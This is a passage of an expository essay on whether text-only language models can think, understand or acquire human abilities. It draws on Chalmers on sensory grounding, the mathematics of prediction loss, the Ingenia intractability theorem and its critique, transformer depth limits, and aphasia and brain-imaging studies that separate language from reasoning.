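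The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, finds a common core in these objections and sets out one version of it as follows:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

The first premise depends on what counts as a sense. If any channel that brings in outside information is enough, a text-only model has a sense because it receives text. If a sense has to provide rich experience like human sight, the model probably has none. Chalmers focuses mostly on the second premise, which he takes to mean that, necessarily, anything that thinks has had the capacity to sense at some time.

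The second premise is a claim about every possible thinker, not only about people. One possible thinker without senses would refute it, even if every human thinker has needed them. Aquinas, for example, held that nothing enters the human intellect except through the senses, but he believed that angels think without any.

Chalmers calls such a being a pure thinker. It can think, but it has never been able to see, hear, feel or even form mental images. He finds a similar case in the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully grown and floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought this man would still know that he existed. The man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has eyes and skin that he isn't using. Chalmers suggests starting with a simpler case, an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic.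 It judges that one plus one is two and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes, and no step of that proof appears to need senses or a body.

Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a system that thinks without senses, with no apparent contradiction, so we should take it to be possible unless someone finds a reason it isn't. The most likely reason would be a discovery about what thinking is. Just as chemists found that water is H₂O, scientists might find that thinking always involves some process that depends on the senses. Chalmers considers several theories that might supply this reason, and says that each has a weak form, which covers some thinking, and a strong form, which covers all of it.

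| Theory | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Sensory experience or representation is part of some concepts, such as "red" | It is part of all concepts, including "two" |
| Externalism | Some thoughts, such as thoughts about water, depend partly on the thinker's surroundings | All thoughts do, including the thought that two plus two is four |
| Embodiment | Processes in the body are part of some thinking | They are part of all thinking, including arithmetic |

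Only the strong forms would rule out pure thinkers, and Chalmers thinks they have much less support. Against the strong form of concept empiricism, he cites reviews of psychological research suggesting that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations, and that non-sensory ones are especially important in mathematics. Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of the strong form for humans, allows that an AI system might have concepts without a sensory basis.

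Putnam gave the classic argument for externalism. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" is a different substance, XYZ. When someone there says "water", she refers to XYZ, although nothing in her head distinguishes her from her double on Earth. This is good evidence that thoughts about water depend on the surroundings. A similar story is hard to construct for "two", because the word has no other substance or object to refer to on the other planet.

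Some thinking may well involve the body, as counting on your fingers does. But reviews that Chalmers cites find it much less plausible that all thinking requires a body, and he sees no reason why arithmetic should require the ability to move.

Conceivability is uncertain evidence. Before anyone knew chemistry, for example, people could have conceived of water without hydrogen. Chalmers admits that his arguments are "far from conclusive". Still, anyone who relies on the second premise needs support for it, and the weak theories don't provide that. If Chalmers is right, a model's lack of senses doesn't by itself show that it can't think. He doesn't claim that any existing model thinks, and the possibility of a pure thinker isn't evidence that pretraining would produce one.

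### What a system with only language would lack

A language model is more than a pure thinker because it exchanges text with people, so Chalmers also considers a "pure thinker/talker", which understands and produces language but has no other senses. It could learn a good deal from what people tell it. After reading that Obama was president from 2009 and comes from Hawaii, it could think about Obama himself, much as people think about politicians they know only from newspapers. The name is grounded through a community, because it reaches the thinker/talker through a chain of speakers that goes back to Obama. Harnad's dictionary student has this grounding too if any Chinese speaker helped write the dictionary. Defenders of Harnad can reply that a chain of speakers may determine whom a name refers to without giving the reader any grasp of what that person is like.

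Chalmers concedes that a thinker/talker would have several limits. It would only partly grasp "red", "painful" and "loud". He compares it to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. A thinker/talker would also lack full concepts of bodily actions such as walking and dancing, and it wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. It could learn the geometry of space but might lack the concept of space that people get from seeing and moving. It also couldn't use "this" or "that" to refer to something in view.

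These limits affect some abilities more than others. Mary can answer many questions about red, such as which fruits are red and what wavelengths the colour covers. Experiments can measure whether text-only models know similar things about colours. But Mary's room has no tomatoes, so she would have to leave it to sort ripe ones from unripe ones by sight. The bicycle is a plainer case, because a model could explain how to balance and still have no way to keep a bicycle upright.

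The newcomer's examples divide in the same way. Planning a journey mostly takes facts and reasoning that people can put into words. Learning a trade such as plumbing also takes hands and a sense of how far a joint will turn before it cracks. A text-only model might notice from a message that a friend is upset, but it could not see it in her face. So if step 4 covers the full range of human abilities, it fails for text-only models, whether or not they think.

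Adding images doesn't necessarily make a model better at other tasks. Chalmers notes that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without the ability to process images on exams such as those for law students, and the scores were usually equal or close. Images can be essential for sorting tomatoes but make little difference on a written exam. The comparison covered only one model, from 2023, and the text-only version had still learned from text written by people who could see.

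### Needing a body to learn and needing one to think

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argue in a 2026 commentary for *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. One objection is that the models have no bodies. According to Erika Johnson of the university, the four respond by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, so the four conclude that intelligence doesn't require motor abilities.

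This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a person has to be able to move in order to reason. It is a weak answer to the grounding objection. Hawking could still see and hear. He had also spent about twenty years walking, talking and handling things before motor neurone disease gradually paralysed him, so he had learned what words like "push", "heavy" and "fall" mean in the ordinary way. A closer comparison would be someone who had never been able to move, and even she would have her senses. (Helen Keller, whom people also mention in this debate, had touch, taste and smell.)

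Hawking's case does help separate the claim that a body is necessary for learning to think from the claim that it is necessary for thinking itself. If only the first is true, someone could lose the use of her body and go on thinking with what she had learned. Chalmers discusses a case in the style of the philosopher Peter Unger that separates the claims completely. In it, a being comes into existence by accident as an exact copy of a person who once had senses but has lost them. The copy has never sensed anything. If it can think, then thinking doesn't require past sensing, even if the original person became able to think through sensing. Some externalists would deny that the copy can think, because its words have no history connecting them to the world.

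The claim about learning is very plausible for people. Chalmers knows of no one who has lived from birth without any functioning sense, including the bodily ones, and considers it very likely that such a person would never come to think. But we can infer little from this about a text-only language model, because that person would have no language either. Children receive words through their ears, eyes or skin, while the model receives them as text. There has never been a human learner who had language and nothing else, so the human case can't show what happens to such a learner.

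With machines, it is also easier to separate how a system learned something from what it needs to use it. If engineers train a network for a year in a robot that handles glasses, then copy the weights to a computer with no cameras or arms, the copy has whatever the network learned about glasses and can answer typed questions just as well. A text-only model has less to work with, because it receives what people wrote after handling glasses, not the state of their brains. If nobody wrote down how hard you can squeeze a wine glass before the stem snaps, or if words can't convey it precisely enough, the model has to infer it from something else or go without.

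## What learning to predict text can guarantee

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights only to improve its text prediction, so if a text-only model works out how hard people can squeeze a wine glass, it does so because this helps it predict text. Step 4 therefore partly depends on the mathematical question of what abilities a system must have if its prediction error is very low.

### The two parts of the loss

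With logarithms to base 2 instead of natural ones, the penalty for each token comes out in bits, and "broke" at 50% costs exactly 1 bit. Let *p* be the probability with which a token really follows the text before it in human writing, and *q* the probability that the model gives it. The average penalty per token, called the loss, then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_p[\log_2 q]}_{\text{loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_p[\log_2 p]}_{\text{entropy of human text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[\log_2 (p/q)]}_{\text{divergence of model from text}}$$

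The symbol 𝔼ₚ means the average over human text. The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor, since people who start a sentence the same way finish it differently. The divergence is the extra penalty for errors in the model's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the real ones for everything people might write.

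Suppose that after "The glass fell on the floor and", half of all writers continue with "broke", a quarter with "shattered" and a quarter with "rolled". The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A model that gives "broke" and "shattered" 25% each and "rolled" 50% has an average loss of 1.75 bits. The extra 0.25 bits is its divergence from the writers' distribution. More training can remove this divergence, but it can't bring the average loss below 1.5 bits.

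Developers can measure a model's loss, but not how much of it comes from the entropy of human text, because nobody knows that entropy exactly. In 1951 Shannon had people guess the next letter of English passages, and from their guesses he could only place the entropy between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Developers therefore can't tell from a low loss how far a model is from the best possible prediction.

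### What a perfect predictor would do

If the divergence were zero, the model's text would have exactly the same distribution as the text it learned from. No reader or program could do better than chance at telling the two apart by the writing alone. If someone typed the first half of a nurse's letter about a burn, the model would continue it as nurses who write such letters do. Such a model would have functional competence as well as fluency, at least in writing, and step 4 would be close to true of it if that step is only about written results.

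The guarantee doesn't cover skills that people never put into text, such as surfing, or situations that they never write about. The divergence is an average that weights each piece of text by how often it occurs. A conversation that nobody would ever have has zero weight, so a model with zero divergence could respond to it in any way. A model with very small divergence could be badly wrong about rare conversations. People often cope with new situations by applying what they know, but low loss on familiar text does not ensure that a model will.

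A perfect predictor would also copy human mistakes. If 30% of people who write about some ailment recommend a useless remedy, it would recommend the remedy 30% of the time. (Post-training that rewards success over imitation can change this.)

No real model has zero divergence, and small divergences add up. At 0.01 bits per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 10 bits. Given a human passage of that length, an ideal detector that knew both the human and the model probabilities and began with even odds would typically reach odds of about 1,000 to 1 that a human wrote it. Readers don't know these probabilities, so a model can be fluent while its divergence is well above zero. We know only that the newcomer's model is fluent, so the guarantee for a perfect predictor doesn't apply to it.

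### A skill worth 0.0033 bits

Suppose that one token in every 1,000 is a digit that depends on a reasoning step, such as the last digit of the total on a bill. Two models are identical except at this token. The first is a guesser, which gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. The second is a solver, which does the addition and gives the right digit a probability of 1.0. The guesser pays log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and the solver pays nothing. Averaged over all the text, the difference is

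$$\frac{\log_2 10 - \log_2 1}{1{,}000} \approx 0.0033 \text{ bits per token}$$

If the solver's loss is 2.5 bits per token, the guesser's is 2.5033, or 0.13% higher. A model could make up that difference without any arithmetic, for example by raising the probability of the right token from 50% to about 50.1% everywhere, perhaps through slightly better choices between "big" and "large". The loss alone therefore isn't enough to determine which skills a model has.

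Readers would also have trouble telling the two models apart. In about two pages of text, the guesser has a nine-in-ten chance of getting one digit wrong, and readers would notice only if they added up the bill. This example is made up, but it shows that a system can be fluent and lack the skill, so step 4 isn't logically necessary.

The same arithmetic also gives some support to step 4. Early in training, a model can lower its loss a great deal by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. After that, much of the remaining improvement comes from rarer tokens that depend on knowledge or reasoning. Over ten trillion tokens, the guesser's extra penalties come to about 33 billion bits. The penalty for each such digit is 3.32 bits, which is larger than that for an average token, so the training algorithm has an error it can reduce. A model could go from guessing these digits to working them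 out while its loss falls by too little to see on a chart, so a flattening loss curve doesn't show that a model has stopped gaining abilities.

### When predicting is harder than writing

Predicting a text can require abilities that were not needed to write it. Suppose someone publishes a page of lines such as "3,233 = 53 × 61". The writer picks two prime numbers, multiplies them and prints the product first. A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to find the factors of 3,233 before it sees them. That takes up to 16 trial divisions, while the writer did only one multiplication.

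With larger primes the gap becomes enormous. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method would let today's computers recover the primes from their product in a human lifetime. A predictor that can't factor the product would incur a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime. Yet the entropy there is almost zero, because the product determines both primes, apart from their order. The entropy is the minimum loss for a predictor with unlimited computing time, and a real model may never get near it.

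Similar cases occur in ordinary writing. A doctor's notes may list a patient's symptoms and then the result of a scan. The doctor copied the result from a screen, but a model that predicts it from the symptoms has to make something like a diagnosis. Training on text could therefore make a model more capable in some respects than the people who wrote the text, and give it a different mix of abilities from theirs.

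But a model doesn't acquire a skill just because the skill would improve its predictions. A model that can't factor large numbers predicts the lines that require factoring less accurately, and still writes just as well about everything else.

### Language as a compressed model of the world

A model that predicts text can also be used to compress it, which means making the file smaller. A program stores only what is needed to correct the model's predictions, so each token takes up about as many bits as its penalty. The average loss is therefore almost exactly the size of the compressed file in bits per token, not counting the model itself.

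Lupyan and colleagues argue that language is already compressed before any model sees it. The word "glass" covers countless objects that differ in shape, weight and colour, and it leaves out most of those differences because speakers rarely need them. They therefore expect a learner that predicts text well to recover a compressed model of the world, including causal links that many researchers thought nobody could learn by passive observation, let alone by passively observing language. They say ChatGPT does "whatever it takes" to predict the next token, an answer they adapt from a social media post.

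Lupyan and colleagues also hold that two abilities emerge as a network learns to predict language, though researchers have often treated them as requirements for learning a language. One is systematicity, meaning that someone who understands "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". The other is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. An untrained network has neither. If Lupyan and colleagues are right, step 4 could be true of language models even though the models, unlike people as step 3 describes them, started without these abilities.

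The thesis is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't prove it. "Whatever it takes" fairly describes what a perfect predictor does, but the guesser does less, and its loss is 0.0033 bits per token higher as a result. Even a perfect predictor might not have recovered the structure people use, because different methods can produce the same text, just as the two ways of working out weekdays give the same answers.

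Lupyan and colleagues describe a more direct test of whether language is special, which compares networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from other data. They expect the networks trained without language to achieve the kinds of intelligence found in animals, but to struggle with analogies, understanding other minds and learning the wide range of skills that people pick up.

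### The Ingenia theorem

Even if some program has human abilities, no practical amount of training may be able to find it. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that another machine could in principle do what people do. But they object to concluding that this is possible in practice, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

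Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, such that

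$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, drawn from the distribution of human data 𝒟. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the score that *A* would get by picking behaviours at random. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. For instance, if *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², a program that would score 50% by chance has to score only 50.01%. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

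The Ingenia theorem is that this task is intractable. No method can do it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, so the time needed soon becomes astronomical as situations get more complex.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove it by way of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a stream of examples, each consisting of a string of *n* zeros and ones with a label of 0 or 1. There is a promise that one of two things is true. Either a fast program of at most a given size gets every label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to say which. This sounds easy, but labels made with a secret encryption key can look random to anyone without the key, even though a short program that contains the key would get them all right. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The rest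 of the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that it produces on new examples. Repeat the process many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin flip, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

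This procedure would be fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the learning method in the first line can't exist. (Like most results of this kind, it relies on conjectures that computer scientists widely believe but have not proved, such as P ≠ NP.)

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no existing system can have solved the problem, because developers trained them all in a feasible amount of time. The systems must instead be "decoys", which look human in casual use but go wrong in exponentially many situations. They claim the same holds for single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and combine the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole. On this view, anyone who finds an AI system very human-like hasn't tested it hard enough.

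### Human data and arbitrary data

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in this proof. The second step feeds the learning method strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people, so the method would have to work on any data that a fast program could generate. But Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour. Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol, 𝒟, for both kinds of data. They actually proved that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce, and computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s.

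Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for photographs in ImageNet", an image collection. The same steps would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, which is trivial.

ImageNet is learnable because photographs have structure, and because the networks that first succeeded had an inductive bias suited to it, meaning a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure too. For example, chess players make legal moves, and English speakers rarely produce strings of random letters. Van Rooij and colleagues think they made Dr Ingenia's task much easier than the real one, so real engineers' task must be at least as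 hard. They did make it easier in several ways, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works on arbitrary data.

Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as arbitrary data. For example, people can follow a written procedure to encrypt messages with a secret list of random numbers, and nobody could learn to predict the results from the messages alone. Guerzhoy agrees but finds this uninteresting, since no person without the list could predict them either. A successful repair would need a hard-to-learn part of human behaviour that matters, and an exact definition of "human-like". He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable.

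When the situation is a passage of ordinary text and the behaviour is the next token, a fluent model does far better than chance. If 100 of 50,000 tokens would make sense at some point, picking at random succeeds 0.2% of the time, while the model nearly always picks a sensible one. This contradicts Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard, which is to do slightly better than chance. It doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how the resources needed grow as situations become more complex, and human behaviour includes much more than text. But the theorem doesn't give a level of complexity at which those resources become impractical, so it can't show that any particular system is a decoy, which would require testing the system.

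The dispute was still open in 2026. That year, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's critique. Van Rooij and Guest also treated the 2024 result as established that year in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, where they again warned against mistaking AI systems for minds.

Guerzhoy adds an argument in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that starts, like the newcomer's, from the premise that people are physical. He notes that a physical process on Earth has already produced organisms that talk. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either something extremely improbable happened here or the conjectures behind the intractability results are wrong. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt the conjectures.

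This argument is weaker than his first one. Evolution didn't have to match a given set of human data, because any talking creature would have counted as a success, and it had billions of years and a whole planet to work with. Van Rooij and colleagues could accept this and still deny that engineers can get a machine to behave like a human by training it on examples. Children are a more awkward case for them, because a child does come to behave like the people around her by learning from a limited number of examples. The obvious explanation is that she is born with a brain suited to this learning, but that is an inductive bias, and the proof gives no reason why a machine couldn't have a suitable one.

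### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by whether they concern what a model can learn or what it could represent even with the best possible weights. He finds that a surprising number are about learning. But there are also limits on representation. For example, a table that looks back a fixed number of words can't add arbitrarily long numbers, however much text goes into it, because long enough numbers won't fit in its window.

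A transformer can do far more than such a table, but its fixed number of layers also limits it. A transformer with 100 layers does 100 rounds of calculation per token, whether the token completes "How are" or answers a hard maths question. Each round can do a huge number of calculations in parallel. But if every step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take per token.

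Suppose five different coins lie under five cups, and a text lists 1,000 swaps, such as "swap the first and fourth cups". To find where each coin ends up, a person would follow the swaps one at a time. A 100-layer transformer that did the same, using one layer per swap, would run out of layers after 100 swaps. A quicker method is to work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring swaps, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The transformer could therefore in principle answer at once, though by a process that few people would use. Even this method runs out of layers if the list is long enough. Complexity theorists have shown that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length, assuming a standard conjecture and limits on the precision of the network's numbers.

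Other calculations have no known shortcut. One is to square a number, take the remainder after dividing by a very large number whose factors are secret, and repeat both steps on the remainder 1,000 times. Cryptographers have designed puzzles based on the belief that nobody can skip steps. If they are right, a 100-layer model almost certainly can't produce the final answer in a single pass.

A chain of thought avoids this limit. If the model writes down where the coins are after each swap, it runs through all its layers thousands of times by the end of the list. Theorists have proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, a transformer with suitable weights can compute anything that an ordinary computer can compute in time that also grows as a fixed power of that length. The proof shows that such weights exist, but not that training will find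 them.

Mistakes are also more likely in longer chains. A model that gets each swap right 99.9% of the time, and never corrects itself, has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 swaps without a mistake. At 99.99% accuracy per swap, the chance is about 90%.

Ordinary text is not ideal for learning to reason this way, because writers leave out most of their intermediate steps. A mathematician may spend a month working between one line of a paper and the next, but during pretraining the model has to predict the second line immediately after the first. Guerzhoy, discussing people who follow procedures with pen and paper, points out that including the intermediate steps in the data may make learning easier.

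## People in whom language and other abilities come apart

People also do a lot of thinking that they never put into words. Brain damage, genetic conditions and unusual childhoods can separate language from thinking much further. These cases let us test step 3, the claim that using language draws on people's other abilities.

The people most often cited in this debate have lost much of their language but can still reason. They show that people can reason without much language, but this doesn't contradict step 3, which is that good language needs reasoning. People who talk well but reason badly would be better evidence against step 3, though their cases are harder to interpret.

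### Calculating without grammar

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, usually from a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men in their late fifties who had severe aphasia after damage to the left side of the brain. None of them could put together a new sentence. One, S.O., had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills.

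In one test, the men heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of a man killing a lion and one of a lion killing a man. Knowing the words wasn't enough to choose correctly, because both pictures showed a man and a lion. All three men did no better than chance. But they correctly solved most subtraction problems in which order also matters, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59.

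| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures (out of 66; guessing gives about 17) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

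The men also understood how brackets work. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but anyone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. S.A. made this kind of mistake four times in 64 problems, P.R. twice and S.O. once.

They could have been turning the sums into words in their heads, but this is unlikely. When S.A. heard a number between 20 and 100, he matched it to the right digits less than half the time, yet he got 19 of 20 additions right, some of them with three-digit numbers.

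The men still understood most single words, however, so their results show that adults can calculate without grammar, but not that they can do so without any language.

People with a large gap between language and other abilities are unusual. About 30% of stroke survivors have trouble with numbers, according to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, and the trouble is worst in people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. But the brain areas for language lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, so one stroke can easily damage both. A few clear exceptions are therefore more informative than the general trend.

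### Knowing what someone else believes

Suppose a chocolate box contains pencils. Someone who hasn't looked inside will expect chocolates, and to predict this you have to set aside what you know. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people think and want.

Some people with severe aphasia can understand what other people believe. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient with very little grammar who passed a test of this ability after Varley's group trained the patient on the task. Ian Apperly and colleagues tested another patient, who could also follow what one person thinks another believes, but who did very badly on tests of planning and self-control.

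A larger study, *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, tested 14 people whose language was declining because of a degenerative brain disease. They watched silent stories about people with false beliefs and judged whether the ending made sense. The patients made more mistakes than healthy people, and those who had the most trouble repeating sentences also tended to do worst. This could mean that grammar helps people think about beliefs, but a degenerative disease can also damage several abilities at once. Studies of single patients are still good evidence that an adult can keep track of beliefs with very little grammar.

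### The language network

Brain scans of healthy people suggest a similar separation. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of such work. Researchers first find each volunteer's language areas by comparing how the brain responds to sentences and to made-up words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". The areas that respond more to sentences form the language network, which lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is also active when people speak or write.

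Researchers then scan the same areas while people do sums, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. The language network responds very little during these tasks. Difficult problems activate a separate set of areas, the multiple demand network, and thinking about other people activates the theory of mind network.

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that thought doesn't need language, and that language reflects the sophistication of human thinking rather than producing it. They say nobody has yet found a kind of thinking that uses the language network, but allow that someone may.

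A scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task needs them. Some earlier studies had found activity during multiplication in the angular gyrus, which researchers often count among the language areas. Two of Varley's three patients had extensive damage there and could still multiply. The third, S.O., had no damage there and was the worst of the three at multiplication. Scans and patient studies together are therefore more convincing than either alone.

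Some linguists reject the conclusion. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory that language does not merely express thoughts but creates them, mainly for communicating with oneself. Such a theory would still have to explain how S.A. could do long sums when he could barely form a phrase.

### Fluent speech with weak reasoning

The important cases for step 3 are people who speak well despite weak reasoning. One of Fedorenko and colleagues' main examples is Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. People with it usually have an intellectual disability, but many are sociable and talk readily in long, grammatical sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues describe the language of people with the syndrome as close to typical, and add that even those who show subtle problems on tests can still understand words and build sentences.

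Other researchers dispute this reading. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that children with Williams syndrome learn language late and by an unusual route, so they don't simply have a normal language system alongside damaged reasoning. Their speech can also seem better than it is because people compare it with their very weak spatial skills. Down syndrome, another of Fedorenko and colleagues' examples, is less convincing because many people with it have marked difficulty with grammar.

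Even on the more favourable reading, these cases show only that someone can be fluent without being good at the kind of reasoning that intelligence tests measure. They don't show speech without thought, because people with Williams syndrome know a great deal about everyday life, understand much of what others tell them and have things they want to say. The cases therefore refute a version of step 3 on which fluent speech needs normal reasoning, but not one on which it needs some reasoning.

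Mahowald and colleagues note that people with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. They fail even when a test uses pictures instead of words, so they have lost the knowledge as well as the words for it. Their sentences may stay grammatical but become vaguer and less informative, with "thing" replacing more and more nouns.

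### Where the two kinds of competence come from

Mahowald, Fedorenko and colleagues based their distinction between formal and functional competence on this evidence. Formal competence is roughly what the language network provides, while functional competence comes from using language together with the rest of the brain.

Suppose a friend says, "Great, another parking ticket." Your language network processes the words and grammar. You also need your theory of mind network to realise that she isn't pleased, and your multiple demand network to work out what three fines of £40 come to. You may also have to remember from earlier in her story that she lent her car to her brother. The language network doesn't seem to keep track of anything longer than a clause, so following a story depends on other areas, which also respond to stories without words.

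Step 3 is therefore false if "using language" means only producing grammatical sentences, but true if it means having most real conversations, which Mahowald and colleagues consider impossible without abilities from outside the language network. So the newcomer is right that people who talk sensibly about many subjects are using much more than grammar.

Mahowald and colleagues also applied the distinction to the language models of the time, which they judged to have nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Among other failures, GPT-3 had trouble adding three-digit numbers and GPT-4 had trouble with larger ones. That judgment is now dated, since it concerned models from 2020 to 2023, and newer ones do such arithmetic easily.

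Mahowald and colleagues accept that a model trained only on language could, in principle, gain much of functional competence, so the distinction does not imply that models will keep failing. They expected a model that mastered both formal and functional competence to need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for each. Developers could build these in, or they might form during training.

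### Reasoning problems in aphasia

Lupyan and colleagues think the case for separation leaves out a lot of evidence. They cite research in which people with aphasia found it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. They also rely on Baldo and colleagues, who compared large groups of stroke patients with and without aphasia, all with damage on the left side of the brain.

Baldo and colleagues tested 37 people with aphasia and 23 without. In one test, participants arranged shuffled pictures into a story, such as the stages of cooking a meal. Those with aphasia scored 35% on average, and the others scored 61%. On a test that takes less reasoning, finding what is missing from a drawing, the averages were 49% and about 69%. Only the difference on the story test remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of brain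 damage.

This is weak evidence that aphasia affects reasoning in particular. The gap was not much larger on the story test than on the drawing test, and more people with aphasia scored in the severely impaired range on the drawings (19%) than on the stories (14%).

Baldo and colleagues' card-sorting experiment provides stronger evidence. People have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the examiner tells them only whether each choice is correct. After a while the examiner changes the rule without warning. The 35 patients without aphasia worked out an average of 4.4 rules out of six, and the 46 with aphasia averaged 2.6. The seven who had the most trouble understanding language worked out one rule at most.

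This result conflicts less with Varley's than it seems to. Varley's patients had little grammar but understood most words, and Baldo and colleagues report that similar patients often did well on their tests too. Baldo and colleagues agree that reasoning doesn't need grammar. But they suspect that it benefits from inner speech (talking to yourself in your head), and that people who can no longer produce meaningful language have lost this as well. They cite experiments in which repeating nonsense syllables disrupted healthy people's reasoning much more than tapping a rhythm did.

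Baldo and colleagues claim that language helps with difficult reasoning, not that such reasoning is impossible without it. They also acknowledge that a single stroke could damage separate but overlapping networks for language and reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues report that some people who have lost all but a few words can still play chess and do arithmetic. Most likely, language helps with some reasoning, such as keeping track of a rule that keeps changing, but much other reasoning doesn't need it.

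### Growing up without language

People with aphasia had language for decades before they lost it, so they can't show whether anyone could acquire the same abilities without it. To find out, researchers study deaf people who grew up without a language. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and some spend years without access to a sign language.

Baldo and colleagues describe "Chelsea", who was born deaf in a rural area and had no hearing aids, language or schooling until she was 32. She did chores and looked after younger siblings, communicating by pointing and miming. Once she had hearing aids, she learned many words but very little grammar, and said things like "Two boy stand the play yard play." She scored in the average range or above at copying patterns with blocks, doing jigsaws and finding what was missing from pictures, but did badly at putting pictures in order. On another test,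 she solved all the problems that required only completing a visual pattern, but only 20% of those that required working out how shapes were related.

Baldo and colleagues attribute this partly to Chelsea's lack of language, but she is only one person, and missing school could also explain it. Her parents left school after the sixth and ninth grades and scored normally, but even six years of school may teach a child a lot about solving puzzles on paper.

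Lupyan and colleagues add that deaf children without early sign language have difficulty with theory of mind and spatial reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that the lack of language does serious harm, but point out that these children can still learn mathematics and a great deal about the world, and can follow chains of cause and effect. They think the children fall behind because other people can't tell them things. Lupyan and colleagues think language also gives people concepts they would otherwise lack.

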